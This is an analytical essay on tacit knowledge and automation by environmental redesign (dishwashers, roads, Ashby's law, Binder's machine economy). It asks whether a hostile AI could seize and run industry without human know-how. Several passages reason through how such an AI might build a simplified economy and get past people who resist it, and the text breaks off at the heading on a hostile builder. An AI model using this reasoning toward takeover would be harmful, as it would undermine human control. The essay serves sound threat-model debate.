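# Rebuilding the world to suit machines as a way around tacit knowledge

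## Tacit knowledge, legibility and two ways to automate a task

Tacit knowledge is know-how that people use but cannot fully put into words or rules. Philosophers have used the idea to explain skill and scientific discovery, and economists to explain why some jobs are hard to automate. Some researchers fear that a very capable AI with its own goals could take control of the world from people, and critics have recently cited tacit knowledge in reply. They argue that intelligence would not be enough, because farms, factories, ports and government offices depend on local knowledge that nobody has written down, and an AI that seized them would not know how to run them.

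Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who covers AI, argued in late 2023 in Understanding AI's *Why I'm not afraid of superintelligent AI taking over the world* that chess is a poor guide to what a superior intellect can do, because both players see the whole board and the rules are simple. Inventing a technology or running an organisation, he wrote, depends at least as much on knowledge as on computing power, and much of that knowledge is held in the heads and private databases of millions of people and firms. Weapons makers, for instance, are unlikely to tell a rogue AI how to make weapons. *Fear Not Malevolent AI Robots*, from the free-market Competitive Enterprise Institute, argues more bluntly that no AI could take over because it is impossible to gather so much scattered information.

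Some AI developers share part of this view. The economics blogger DBx (2026) quotes a July 2026 *Wall Street Journal* report in which the AI company Thinking Machines describes productive knowledge as "tacit, local, fleeting, and held privately". The company argues that anyone who tries to pool such knowledge for a centralised intelligence will meet the difficulty that defeated central planners. (Its subject is centralised intelligence in general, not a hostile one.)

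Lee gave the most concrete version of the objection in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a 2026 debate with Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation organisation METR. Lee imagined that everyone who works in the semiconductor industry vanished, leaving the machines and the textbooks. The rest of humanity might need decades to restart the chip plants, Lee argued, because thousands of people in Taiwan know things such as which settings a particular machine needs to avoid a particular fault. Cotra replied that companies will already have trained AI systems on that knowledge, since automating the work is profitable, and that a generally intelligent AI could work out the rest by reading and experimenting efficiently.

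In both of Cotra's answers, the AI ends up with the knowledge or something as good. Another possible answer is that the AI might not need it. Engineers have often automated a job without capturing what the workers knew, by changing the workplace so that the job no longer required that knowledge.

### What Polanyi and Hayek argued

In *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), the chemist turned philosopher Michael Polanyi started from the fact that "we can know more than we can tell". His earlier article *Tacit Knowing* (1962) uses the example of a familiar face. Any description a witness can give of a person will usually fit millions of others, yet the witness could pick that person out at a glance. The British police of the time kept a slide file of 550 facial characteristics, such as eyes, lips and chins, from which witnesses put together a likeness. Even then, the likeness was only one clue among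 others.

Polanyi's explanation is that people attend to the whole face while relying on details they do not attend to. Shifting attention to the details spoils the performance, as when a player looks at the bat and misses the ball. He allowed that the details could be discovered. Motion studies can identify some of the muscular acts in a skill, and it may be possible to find out how cyclists keep their balance. But a learner who has mastered the fragments must still learn the knack of combining them.

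*The Use of Knowledge in Society*, by the economist Friedrich Hayek (1945), argued against the central planning of economies. Hayek granted that planners could perhaps gather scientific knowledge by appointing the right experts, but he thought they could not gather "the knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place". One of his examples is a shipper who makes a living by filling the empty or half-filled journeys of tramp steamers, cargo ships that sail without a fixed schedule. A planning board would have to work from statistics, which lump together things that differ in location and quality, and the shipper's business depends on those differences. Hayek concluded that such decisions must stay with the "man on the spot", who can learn from prices what he needs to know about the rest of the economy.

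Hayek's shipper does not really have tacit knowledge in Polanyi's sense, although writers on AI tend to merge the two arguments. The shipper could tell anyone about the half-empty ship in one sentence, but that fact is one among millions and soon goes out of date. The skill of balancing on a bicycle lasts and is much the same in every town, but no cyclist can convey it to a beginner in words. An AI with enough sensors and fast communications might therefore make a lot of progress on Hayek's problem but none on Polanyi's.

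Hayek also wrote that economic problems arise "always and only in consequence of change". His problem would disappear if things went on as expected, because nobody would have anything new to decide. He did not believe that real industry met this condition. Even a large, highly mechanised plant relies on its surroundings to meet unexpected needs, such as roof tiles and stationery for its forms.

### Legibility, simplification and metis

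In *Seeing Like a State*, the political scientist James C. Scott provides a vocabulary for describing changes to the surroundings themselves. Scott set out to explain why states have so often treated nomads and other mobile people as enemies, and came to see forced settlement as an attempt to make a society legible. Legibility is the degree to which an outsider can record, measure and direct a place, a population or a process. Premodern rulers knew very little about their subjects' land, wealth or even identity. Later rulers learned much more through permanent surnames, standard weights and measures, and cadastral surveys (maps of landholdings, drawn up for taxation).

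Such measures worked partly by simplification, which means removing variation from a system so that it fits a standard description or procedure. Scott compares official records to abridged maps, which show only the parts of life that interest the official. But a state can also make life conform to the map. When officials draw up a register of taxable owners and the courts enforce its categories, they create a new system of landholding.

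Scott's example is the beehive. In old straw hives, the brood chambers and honey cells followed a complicated pattern that varied from hive to hive, so harvesting the honey usually meant driving off the bees and often destroying the colony. A modern hive has a "queen excluder", which stops the queen from laying eggs above a certain level and so keeps the honey apart from the brood. The wax cells hang in vertical frames, nine or ten to a box, separated by exactly the gap that bees leave open as a passage instead of filling with comb. The beekeeper can lift out a frame, check on the queen, judge the honey by weight, add or remove standard units, and take only as much honey as the colony can spare and still survive the winter.

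The hive standardises what the beekeeper must see and reach, but the bees still make the honey as they always did, and the beekeeper still doesn't know how. Designing the hive also required learning how wide a gap bees tolerate. This kind of legibility lets a manager run a system without most of the knowledge inside it, provided that whoever has that knowledge stays and keeps working.

Scott calls people's knowledge of this kind metis, a classical Greek word for practical skill learned through long experience in particular, changing conditions. Metis overlaps with Polanyi's tacit knowledge and Hayek's knowledge of time and place, but Scott is not a follower of Hayek. Scott argues that large firms simplify the world as eagerly as states do, except that capitalists' simplifications must be profitable. Scott's central claim is that formal schemes depend on metis that they cannot create.

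### Autor's two routes

In *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth* (2014), the economist David Autor applied Polanyi's remark to automation. A conventional programmer has to understand every step of a task and write it down, which is impossible if people cannot explain how they do it. Autor calls this Polanyi's paradox, though the legal philosopher John Danaher pointed out in a 2015 essay for the think tank IEET that it is not strictly a paradox but a constraint on what engineers can easily automate. Autor saw engineers either trying to get round the paradox with machine learning or using what he calls environmental control, which "bows to" it.

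Machine learning replaces the written rule with examples. If a programmer writes a rule that a chair must have legs, arms, a seat and a back, it will exclude many chairs, and a looser rule will let in tables. A learning algorithm instead infers from a large set of labelled pictures which features make an object more or less likely to be a chair, so nobody has to define one. Autor had doubts about how far this could go, and reported that some researchers expected such systems to be right on average but miss the most important exceptions. But he was writing in 2014, when a network of 16,000 processors that could identify cats in YouTube images was still a notable result.

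Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, argue that AI is now turning much local knowledge into something that firms can store and copy. They model the consequences with a headquarters and two local managers, who might run cafés in a franchise. Each café has a physical asset, such as its ovens, and an information asset, the manager's knowledge of the neighbourhood, and the ovens are worthless without the knowledge. If the knowledge cannot leave the manager, total surplus is higher when the manager owns the ovens, which is a formal version of Hayek's conclusion. Ownership gives the manager something to fall back on if talks with headquarters fail, and so a stronger reason to learn local tastes, while the incentives of headquarters stay the same.

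Once AI makes the knowledge transferable, the answer depends on two quantities. The first, λ, is the factor by which a manager's extra effort becomes more productive when headquarters directs both cafés' assets together. The other, α, is the fraction of that effort's productivity with one café's assets that the manager could achieve without headquarters. Central ownership is then sure to be better whenever

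λ > 1 + 3α.

If managers could achieve a fifth as much alone (α = 0.2), a coordination gain of more than 60 per cent would be enough to favour headquarters. The model covers parties who bargain and cooperate, so it only partly addresses Lee's objection. It gives a reason to expect firms to collect local knowledge in central systems, but it doesn't imply that people would hand that knowledge to an AI they feared.

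Cosmos Institute's *AI won’t fix central planning* disputes that AI can capture such knowledge. Its main example is a bank manager who senses, in a meeting about extending a loan, that something is wrong with the borrower. A company could record many such meetings and train a model on them, but somebody would have to choose what to record, and might keep the transcript and the loan's outcome while leaving out the handshake and the pauses. The training data would already contain human judgements about what matters. This is a fair point about any one dataset, but it is weaker as a limit in principle, since a company can add cameras and microphones when it finds that a model is missing something.

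The essay also concedes an awkward point, that cars now drive themselves even though Polanyi thought no schooling in the theory of the motorcar could replace a driver's skill. Cosmos Institute explains this by saying that driving takes place in a physically constrained environment and requires a narrow range of actions. That is true, but people created much of the constraint by building roads.

Autor uses the term "environmental control" for making a task automatable by simplifying the surroundings in which the machine works. Car factories use robots to fit windshields to new vehicles on the assembly line, but companies that replace broken windshields send technicians, even though the glass and the car may be identical. A technician has to remove the broken windshield, prepare the frame and fit a new one. In 2014, this required far more adaptability than any robot had. On the assembly line,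 every car arrives new, in the expected position, with a clean frame. Nobody had to extract the technician's know-how and give it to the robot, because the situations that call for it don't arise in the factory.

Roads show the same method on a much larger scale. A car is powerful and reliable but, as Autor puts it, "remarkably helpless", since it needs a smooth paved surface, which is almost never found in nature. People levelled and paved the land, so engineers didn't have to give the car a mule's ability to pick its way over rocks. Autor cites an estimate that hard surfaces, mostly roads and parking lots, cover 43,000 square miles of the lower 48 American states, an area about the size of Ohio.

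Google's self-driving car of 2014 is a less obvious case, because engineers mapped the road in advance instead of altering it. The car followed maps that showed the exact position of roads, signals and signs, and the engineers kept it to places where the maps were accurate. When the road did not match the map, the car prompted its human operator to take over. Autor likened it to a train on invisible tracks. Mapping roads this way can be much cheaper than rebuilding them.

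Engineers can also combine the two routes, as Danaher argued against Autor. They can simplify a workplace, collect data from it, and train machines to work better there. Amazon's Kiva warehouses, where robots carry uniform shelves to human pickers, are an obvious place to try this.

Environmental control suggests an answer to Lee's question about the chip plants that differs from both of Cotra's. An AI that could not learn what the Taiwanese technicians know might build a plant that didn't require their knowledge. Autor's examples leave open whether an AI could simplify a whole economy this way to suit its own models. People did all the simplifying in those examples, and they used plenty of know-how to do it. Road crews had to cope with rock and mud so that drivers would not have to. The simplified places also depend on an economy that nobody has simplified to the same degree. Windshield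 robots need glass, spare parts and electricity from it, which is Hayek's point about the roof tiles.

The schemes Scott describes in *Seeing Like a State*, including Soviet collectivisation and the forced resettlement of Tanzanian villagers, harmed the people they were meant to help and eventually failed their designers too. An indifferent agent, one whose goals give no weight to human welfare, would not care about the harm to people, except where they were still useful or dangerous to it. It would still have reason to avoid the designers' failure, in which a simplified system stops producing what its builder wanted because the builder removed something the system needed.

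## The case for rebuilding surroundings to suit machines

Autor's examples of windshield robots and paved roads illustrate a more general argument, that workers need know-how largely because their work varies, such as when a frame has rusted, a delivery is late, or a customer wants something odd. On this view, Polanyi's paradox limits machines only while that variation remains. Changing the surroundings can also be cost-effective, because one paved road serves every car that later drives on it.

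### Enveloping

The philosopher Luciano Floridi calls this method enveloping. In robotics, an envelope is the three-dimensional space that a robot can reach. *Children of the Fourth Revolution* (Floridi, 2011) extends the term to any surroundings that people build to fit a machine's limits. A dishwasher is a simple example. It cannot find a dirty plate on a table, pick it up or tell when it is clean, so people load the plates into racks inside a closed cabinet, where the machine sprays them with hot water for a set time. The plates come out about as clean as they would from a sink, though the machine works very differently from a person washing by hand.

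Floridi attributed the success of AI in general to changes in its surroundings. He distinguished engineering AI, which tries to reproduce the results of intelligent behaviour, from cognitive AI, which tries to produce intelligence itself. In 2011 he judged engineering AI a great success and cognitive AI a "dismal disappointment". He argued that drones and driverless vehicles were getting around with less trouble because their surroundings had come to suit them.

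Floridi (2016), in *Humans have nothing to fear from intelligent machines*, used car factories to argue against fears of superintelligence. He wrote of industrial robots, "We do not unleash them in the world to build cars". Instead, people build artificial environments around them. He concluded that smart machines were no step towards a mind that could dominate humanity. Ten years on, his argument offers little reassurance, because AI systems have become far more capable than he expected. Such a system could use enveloping to get work out of machines that are not clever, for example by designing a car factory whose robots do not need to think.

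Enveloping has also spread well beyond factories. In *Enveloping the World*, Floridi points to the growing number of sensors, satellites, radio tags and online documents. He also cites financial markets, where all the relevant data are machine-readable and programs can act on them in fractions of a second. A trading program receives orders as numbers, so it doesn't need to read faces in a trading pit.

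Lee objected that real life, unlike chess, has no visible board and no short list of rules. Floridi draws a similar contrast between chess and football in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). The rules of chess generate every possible move, so the chess program AlphaZero could produce its own games to learn from. The rules of football only forbid some of the things players might do with a ball. Lee treats this difference as a limit on AI, but Floridi expects people to keep making the world more like chess by turning difficult tasks, which take skill, into complex ones, which take a lot of computation but little skill. He doesn't show how far this can go. Illegal moves don't count in chess, but in a warehouse things can happen that the rules don't allow for, such as a pallet falling over.

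Floridi worries about the people who live in these surroundings. He wrote in 2011 that technologies may "constrain us to adjust to them" because that is the best, or only, way to make things work. He hoped that designers who saw this coming could avoid the worst distortions and put up with the rest. Dishwasher owners make mild adjustments of this kind when they learn to scrape the plates, stack them in the racks and stop buying knives with wooden handles. These adjustments are part of what makes the dishwasher work, so an AI trying to do without people could copy the cabinet and racks but would still need something to load them.

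### Simon's ant

Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI research, made a related point in *The Psychology of Thinking* by describing an ant walking home across a beach shaped by wind and waves. The ant climbs a dune at an angle and goes round a pebble. Drawn on paper, its irregular path could pass for that of a skier or a boat tacking upwind. But the ant has only a rough sense of where home lies and deals with each obstacle as it comes. Simon concluded that the path shows "a complexity in the surface of the beach, not a complexity in the ant".

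Simon offered this as a hypothesis that could be tested by checking whether a few simple rules account for what the ant does. A small robot that approached steep slopes at an angle and went round whatever it could not climb might leave much the same track. He then proposed the same hypothesis about people, whose behaviour may look complicated largely because their surroundings are complicated.

If Simon was right, an expert's working day is a poor measure of what a machine would need to replace the expert. An engineer who levelled the beach could use something simpler than an ant. But Simon limited his claim to thinking and counted most of a person's memory as part of the environment. Lee's technicians keep much of their knowledge of chip-making machines in memory, so Simon's comparison does not imply that they know little. It does suggest that much of what they know is about handling quirks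 of the machines and materials, which an engineer might be able to remove. The ant also manages well on a rough beach, so a few rules and some feedback can take less work than levelling the sand.

In *The Sciences of the Artificial*, Simon (1996) described the choice more generally. An artifact works when its inner workings suit its surroundings, and a designer can change either. Eighteenth-century clockmakers struggled to build a clock that would keep time on a pitching ship accurately enough for a navigator to find the longitude. Such a clock needed delicate properties that were useless on land. A clock that fails at sea may still work well on a mantelpiece, but moving it there does not help the navigator, who needs the time on board.

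### Ashby's law of requisite variety

In *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), the English psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby worked out a limit on what a controller can achieve in given surroundings. He began by comparing two kinds of defence. A tortoise's shell blunts all sorts of bites and blows so that they barely disturb the flesh inside. A fencer without armour has to watch the opponent and meet each attack with the right parry. Both methods keep the body's essential variables, such as blood volume, within safe limits, but only the fencer needs information about the coming attack.

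Ashby represented control as a game on a table of letters. Player D, for disturbance, picks a row. Player R, for regulator, sees the row and picks a column, and the letter where they meet is the outcome. R wants the same outcome every time. Ashby assumed that no column contains the same letter twice, so R can hold the outcome steady only by picking a different column for each row. With nine rows and three columns, R runs out of columns after three rows, and the nine rows together must produce at least 9/3 = 3 different outcomes.

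Variety here means the number of distinct situations a controller may face, or of distinct responses it can make. Ashby usually measured it in logarithms, which turn the division into a subtraction. His more general version uses entropy, H, the average uncertainty about a quantity in bits. If there are n equally likely possibilities, the entropy is log₂ n. The law is then

H(E) ≥ H(D) − H(R),

where H(D) is the entropy of the disturbances, H(R) that of the controller's responses and H(E) that of the outcomes. In Ashby's words, "only variety can destroy variety", or, less grandly, a controller with few responses leaves much of a varied world uncontrolled.

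The main assumption is that if the controller always did the same thing, the outcomes would vary at least as much as the disturbances. In symbols, H(E|R) ≥ H(D|R), where the bar means "once R is known". The proof takes one line:

H(D) + H(R|D) = H(R) + H(D|R) ≤ H(R) + H(E|R) ≤ H(R) + H(E).

The first two expressions are equal because both give the joint entropy of D and R. The next step uses the assumption, and the last uses the fact that knowing R cannot increase the average uncertainty about E. Rearranging gives H(E) ≥ H(D) + H(R|D) − H(R). The extra term, H(R|D), measures how much the controller's response varies for the same disturbance. This term is never negative, and a controller does best when it is zero.

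Suppose parcels reach a machine at any of 64 equally spaced and equally likely angles, and the owner wants them all to leave facing the same way. The disturbances have entropy H(D) = log₂ 64 = 6 bits. The machine can turn a parcel back by 0 to 7 steps, which gives it 8 responses, or at most 3 bits. At least 6 − 3 = 3 bits must therefore remain, so the machine can at best send the parcels out facing eight different ways. The owner could buy a machine with 64 settings, or fix guide rails along the belt so that parcels arrive only at the eight angles from 0 to 7 steps. With the rails, H(D) falls to 3 bits, the lower limit falls to zero, and the same machine can turn every parcel to face the same way.

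The rails have to deliver the right eight angles. If they delivered every eighth angle instead, H(D) would still be 3 bits, but the machine could never make any two of those angles match. The law sets a minimum for the remaining variety but does not guarantee that a controller can reach it, so whoever puts up the rails must know which variations the machine can handle.

Averages can also hide exceptions, the cases that an automated process was not designed for and that someone or something else must handle. Suppose 90 per cent of parcels arrive at one of the angles the machine can correct, and the other 63 angles share the rest equally. The entropy of the disturbances drops to about 1.1 bits, well below the machine's 3-bit maximum. Yet 56 of the 64 angles would still defeat it, and about 9 per cent of parcels would leave facing the wrong way. (The H(R) in the formula is the variety of the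 responses the machine actually makes, which falls too when most parcels need the same turn.)

Ashby allowed for passive defences, such as a shell, as well as active ones, such as a fencer's parries. If the surroundings absorb K bits of variety before it affects the outcome, the limit becomes H(E) ≥ H(D) − K − H(R). The guide rails fit this version too, since they absorb 3 of the 6 bits. In *The Law of Requisite Variety*, Francis Heylighen and Cliff Joslyn object that this kind of buffering contradicts the slogan that only variety can destroy variety. Their example is a bacterium, which can only move about randomly more or less often, yet finds food and avoids poisons in quite a complicated environment. Their point counts against the slogan more than against the inequality, but it also means that a designer can look for surroundings that settle down by themselves.

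Writers disagree about how informative the law is. Dewhurst (1991), in *The Status of Requisite Variety*, calls it a limited tautology that may lead designers to miss other options. The statistician Cosma Shalizi, in his notebook page *W. Ross Ashby, 1903–1972*, calls it a very simple theorem with profound consequences. Ashby himself said it owed nothing to experiment. The law shows that a designer can trade rebuilding against making a more adaptable machine, and roughly at what rate, but it does not show that rebuilding is cheaper.

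Ashby also noted that it may be impossible to start a very large system from the same standard state each time, and the unknown starting state then adds to the disturbances. A process that can always start from the same state avoids this problem. An economy, for example, can't easily be reset each morning as a parcel belt can.

AI researchers later considered agents that rebuild their own surroundings. Hammond (1990), in *Learning and Enforcement*, asked how an agent might impose order on its surroundings to improve its planning and learning. Hammond and Converse (1991), in *Stabilizing Environments to Facilitate Planning and Activity*, pointed out that an agent that stays in one place for a long time can create and maintain regularities as well as discover them. People do this when they hang their keys on the same hook every evening so they don't need to become good at finding them.

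### Stable regions, and the wish to be rid of metis

Martin Sustrik's 2026 review of *Seeing Like a State*, summarised in PulseAugur's *Book review highlights limits of local knowledge vs. central planning*, argues that metis, or local practical knowledge, is valuable but inherently risky, and that Scott neglected successes of planning such as the Green Revolution. Scott's readers often conclude instead that local knowledge is good and simplification bad. A pendulum hanging over three magnets illustrates the alternative to skill. When released, it swings until it comes to rest at one of the magnets. From some starting points, the slightest shift changes which magnet it reaches, and the boundaries between starting points with different outcomes are tangled at every scale, so a steadier hand helps little. Elsewhere there are broad patches from which it always ends at the same magnet.

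Someone who has to start the pendulum in a tangled region can watch it and nudge it as it swings. With years of practice, they might develop a feel for which nudges help, which is roughly what Scott means by metis. The other method is to start the pendulum in the middle of a broad patch, where nobody needs that feel or even a good prediction. In Ashby's terms, the magnets and friction supply the K.

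This is a good picture of what the parcel rails do, but it leaves out some of the work. Somebody has to find a patch that leads to the magnet they want and be able to put the pendulum there. The patch must also be wide enough to allow for the knocks the pendulum will get on the way. Choosing the starting point may have taken a lot of skill, even though the swing itself needs none.

People who depend on metis often wish they didn't have to. A family with a small tropical plot may know exactly which crops to mix and where to plant them, but if two crops fail the children go hungry, and the parents may hope that those children will get government jobs. The economists Abhijit Banerjee and Esther Duflo report in *Poor Economics* that many poor people who run tiny businesses would rather have a steady wage. Similarly, a software engineer may rescue a failing website by restarting the database on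 a hunch, then spend the afternoon writing a rule to catch the fault automatically, so that nobody has to guess next time.

Scott described a less voluntary loss of practical knowledge, or metis. Horning, in *The slovenly wilderness*, quotes his warning that it would be "a serious error" to treat the destruction of metis as a mere by-product of economic progress. Scott thought that states and large firms tend by their nature to replace it with formulas that only the centre can read. Horning sees the same tendency in AI companies, which want customers to believe that their systems can do without people's situated knowledge. Both accounts can be true of the same workplace, since a farmer may want a safer income without wanting somebody else to own the farm. That wish still matters to the argument because the people who know most about what goes wrong may help to design it away, like the engineer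 whose experience of the fault made the automatic rule a good one.

### When rebuilding pays

Rebuilding costs a lot at the start and saves a little on each case afterwards, so it suits work that repeats. Let F be the cost of the new surroundings, N the number of cases they will handle and s the saving on an ordinary case. If a fraction e of cases are exceptions, and each costs an extra x to put right, the change pays when

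N(s − ex) > F.

A parcel hall might cost $10 million to rebuild and save $2 a parcel. If 1 per cent of parcels are exceptions that cost $50 each, the net saving averages $1.50 a parcel, and the owner recovers the $10 million after about 6.7 million parcels. If 5 per cent are exceptions, the owner loses an average of 50 cents a parcel, so the loss grows with volume.

The exception rate depends mostly on control over what comes in. A car factory can refuse a bent frame, but a technician who repairs windshields has to take the car as it is, and emergency crews have even less choice. Rebuilding also works badly against an opponent, who will look for whatever the design left out, as a fencer looks for an attack the other's defence doesn't cover. People resisting an AI would have every reason to create exceptions that its simplified factories couldn't handle.

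The precision of the work also matters, because smaller variations disturb more precise work. Chip plants are already among the most thoroughly enveloped places on earth, with filtered air, steady temperatures and floors that damp vibration, but Lee's technicians still work inside them. Faults too small to matter in a parcel hall can ruin a chip, so a plant without those technicians would have to remove much finer variations than its builders have managed so far, or use machines that can deal with them.

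## The case that an AI could build a simplified economy of its own

An AI operating without people would have no use for much of the existing economy, such as schools, restaurants and hospitals. It would need electricity, chips and machines, along with the mines, refineries and roads that supply the plants making them. These industries involve fewer kinds of task than the economy as a whole. Since most of the facilities would be new, the AI could also choose designs that avoid the tasks hardest for machines.

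Damon Binder, a physicist by training and a senior researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, sets out a detailed version of this argument in his 2026 series *The AI Industrial Explosion*. He assumes that somebody has developed artificial general intelligence (AGI), and he does not have a hostile AI in mind. His summary of the series, *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), defines AGI as AI smart enough to do the work humans can do at a competitive cost. Binder asks how fast physical production could grow once AGI exists and, in the fifth part of the series, whether anyone would know which machines to build in place of human workers.

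### An economy with hardly any consumers

Binder uses US government input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. They show, for example, how much electricity and ore go into aluminium, and how much aluminium goes into aircraft. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s, and in 1945 he used it to project American steel needs for 1950 to within a couple of percentage points. Binder replaces the workers in each industry with robots and chips, which the economy can make for itself, and calculates how fast the economy could grow if it reinvested everything it made.

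The calculation is easiest to follow for an economy with a single good. Suppose each dollar of yearly output uses up *a* dollars of materials and requires *k* dollars of plant, and a fraction δ of the plant wears out every year. The remaining 1 − a dollars can go into new plant, so the growth rate is

g = (1 − a)/k − δ.

With made-up values of a = 0.4, k = 0.75 and δ = 0.1, growth is 0.6/0.75 − 0.1 = 0.7 a year, so output doubles in about a year. Binder's calculation covers 402 industries and finds the mix that grows fastest. Using American production methods of 2017, he gets a doubling time of roughly a year, or somewhat under two years once he allows for construction lags. Making the robots and chips ten times as expensive hardly changes the result, so the economy could still grow quickly even if the machines were much clumsier than people.

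This economy consists mostly of construction, machinery, electrical equipment, computers and other heavy industry. Consumer goods and most services have almost vanished, along with the waiters, doctors, babysitters and lawyers whom people often mention when arguing about what AI can automate. Research is optional because the economy can grow by making more copies of existing designs. Another part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* goes further and removes equipment and services that exist only to accommodate human workers, such as a mine's canteen.

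The tables measure purchases, so they leave out what the buyers and sellers know. Like the statistics Hayek distrusted, they also group together plants that make quite different things. These omissions matter little when estimating how much steel a machine economy would use, but they leave the tables with too little information to run a steelworks.

### The tasks that remain

Binder uses O*NET, a US government database of occupations, to find out what workers in these industries do. He breaks each occupation into its work activities, weights each activity by the number of people who perform it, and sorts the activities by what a machine would need to take them over. Work that requires movement and dexterity makes up 33 per cent of the total. About half of this manual work is in factories, 32 per cent is outdoors in the field, and 18 per cent is maintenance and repair.

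| Kind of task | Share of labour | Binder's replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Unnecessary, or possible to do remotely | about 53% | Nothing, or AI software |
| Operating machines such as cars and cranes | 6% | Sensors on the machine, with an AI at the controls |
| Reading instruments, measuring and inspecting | 8% | Fixed sensors, or drones and walking robots that carry them |
| Manual work in factories | about 16% | Robot arms, simple grippers, conveyors and wheeled robots |
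| Manual work in the field | about 11% | New construction machines with arms and exchangeable tools |
| Maintenance and repair | about 6% | Roughly human-shaped robots, and equipment designed for them |

Most of the remote work is routine data collection, paperwork and coordination. Binder thinks it undemanding, and notes that a smaller share of these jobs require a degree than of remote jobs across the American workforce. But Hayek's objection applies to this work too. His shipper's job would count as remote today, and an O*NET entry can list "coordination" without including any of the local knowledge it takes. The machine economy would make fewer products than the present one, which should make it easier to coordinate. But an economy that doubles every year is always changing, and Hayek thought the coordination problem arose from change.

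Binder's argument is stronger for factories, because their designer controls the building, the machines and the flow of parts. Machines already do the skilled part of many jobs that look as if they need hands. For example, automatic screwdriving stations detect a crossed thread from the twisting force, and taping heads keep the tape at a set tension. A person often still feeds in and positions the parts, but that takes much less dexterity than the job once did.

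The roboticist Rodney Brooks objects that human dexterity depends on touch, which uses some 17,000 receptors in the skin of the hand, and that robot builders have barely tried to reproduce this sense. Binder accepts that robot hands are worse than human ones but doubts that this matters much for industry. Amputees farm and weld with split-hook prostheses, which are two rigid fingers worked by a cable. The comparison shows that a crude gripper can do a lot, provided its controller is as resourceful as a person.

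Binder's evidence on field work is thinner. Excavators, concrete pumps and cranes already do much of the heavy work on an industrial site, and builders can choose flat land and repeat a few designs many times. Some work is still done by hand, such as joining buried pipes and bolting steel beams. Binder says a rigorous study would grade each of these tasks by how close machines are to doing it, but he hasn't done this and relies on the general impression that the pieces are large and the work is coarse.

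Maintenance and repair is the smallest of the manual groups but probably the hardest to automate. Breakdowns are irregular, and repairers often have to reach into cramped spaces between other equipment. A group's share of workers is also a poor measure of how much depends on it. If a pump fails and no machine can install a new one, the plant stops, even if only a few people used to maintain the pumps.

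### Designing the hard tasks away

Binder's answer to the repair problem is partly better robots and partly control over the environment they work in. An electrician who threads wire through a conduit, or protective pipe, can't see the wire and has to push it round bends by feel. If a designer lays out the cable runs so that a machine can reach them along their whole length, the wires still have to cross the building, but nobody has to thread them.

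Dowel pins do something similar for alignment. A dowel pin is a short, accurately made rod that sticks out of one part and fits into a hole in another. A fitter joining two heavy parts without pins has to nudge one until the bolt holes line up. Pins let the parts fit together only in the right position, so a robot that brings them close enough can push them together. Binder would combine the pins with machine-mateable fittings, connectors that a machine can join without fingers, which engineers already use in seabed construction. Like the guide rails in the parcel example, the pins and fittings reduce the variation the machine has to handle.

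Prefabrication moves awkward work from the site to a factory, where it is easier to do. Manufacturers already build whole power rooms for industrial sites, test them in the factory and ship them as single units, so the crew on site makes a few large connections instead of hundreds of small ones. Repairs can be simplified in a similar way, by replacing whole modules. A robot pulls out the failed module and slides in a new one, and other machines repair the old module on a bench or scrap it. Airlines and data centres already make repairs this way. The owner has to keep spare modules and will throw away some good parts, but this waste is tolerable if modules are cheap to make. According to the summary of Forethought's podcast interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, a fast-growing economy is better off with cheap, disposable infrastructure anyway.

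Binder guesses that engineers who had to automate everything today would fail at a few per cent of tasks and could automate a larger share only awkwardly. The hardest tasks include working by feel in places nobody can see, such as on connectors behind flanges or fasteners inside cabinets, because current grippers have almost no sense of touch. Assembling wire harnesses, the branching bundles of cables inside cars and other machines, is also among the hardest. Machines can cut, strip and crimp the wires, but people still route nearly all of them by hand, because cables have no fixed shape and hardly any two harnesses are alike. Binder is less worried about tasks that require pushing hard in an awkward position. A person braced against something firm can push about three times as hard as one standing free, and a robot could clamp itself in place.

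Most of the blind work is in old equipment designed for human hands. Binder expects owners to keep people on for some of this work and to scrap some of the equipment early. An AI that built its own economy from scratch would have much less old equipment to deal with, although it would have to make the first new machines in existing plants.

### From the operator to the designer

Each of these changes removes something an operator had to know but adds something a designer must find out. Whoever specifies the dowel pins must know how accurately the factory can drill the holes and how far the parts will move when they get hot. Repair by replacement works well only if the designer puts parts that fail together in the same module, and the people who know which parts fail together are mostly those who have been repairing them.

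The change can still be a large gain. An electrician's feel for a difficult conduit helps only where the electrician is, so every site needs somebody with that skill, whereas a good design can go to a thousand sites as a file. The machine economy would repeat a few designs, so it would need practical knowledge in far fewer places than today's economy does, and could put much more effort into acquiring it there.

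An AI would still have to acquire the tacit knowledge its simplified economy needs. Binder expects the first robots and plants to have faults, which the AIs operating them would report and correct over a build-out of several years. He calls this engineering rather than new science. That is probably right for a machine that lifts steel beams, but it is less reassuring for the chip plants in Lee's objection.

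This case depends heavily on the assumption of AGI. Binder argues that an AI able to do every remote job must already be good at picking up tacit knowledge, and could then copy what it had learned to any number of machines. He also writes that a process that goes right 99.9 per cent of the time is good enough, as long as the AI notices the failures and can direct the robot arms to put them right. On a line that handled 10,000 parts a day, the AI would have about ten failures to correct daily. In the earlier cost formula, AGI lowers *x*, the extra cost of an exception, and so makes many more kinds of rebuilding worthwhile.

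Binder's case cannot settle the dispute about tacit knowledge by itself. A critic who thinks an AI could not learn what technicians know will reject its premise, and anyone who accepts the premise has already accepted most of Cotra's reply to Lee. Binder does add a reason to think that the physical side of the work would not be the main obstacle. A less capable AI would gain more from simple surroundings, because it would be worse at handling exceptions, but it would also be worse at designing such surroundings. The writer who reposted the same interview (Moorhouse, 2026, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*) on a forum objected more broadly that Binder shows an industrial explosion is possible but says very little about how likely it is.

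In Binder's series, people also remain available to work throughout the build-out. Binder calculates that if machines could do 19 of every 20 tasks, the workers freed from those tasks could take on the twentieth, and production could grow twentyfold before it ran short of people. He expects engineers to have automated the remaining tasks by then. Most of these workers would be new to the job, and Binder cites Davidson and Hadshar's *The Industrial Explosion* for the idea that an AI could direct people through unfamiliar manual work with little training. Whether it could depends on the task. Almost anyone can plug in a cable if told which cable and where, but Polanyi's point about bicycles suggests that instructions would help much less with a skill that takes years to learn.

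### If the builder is hostile

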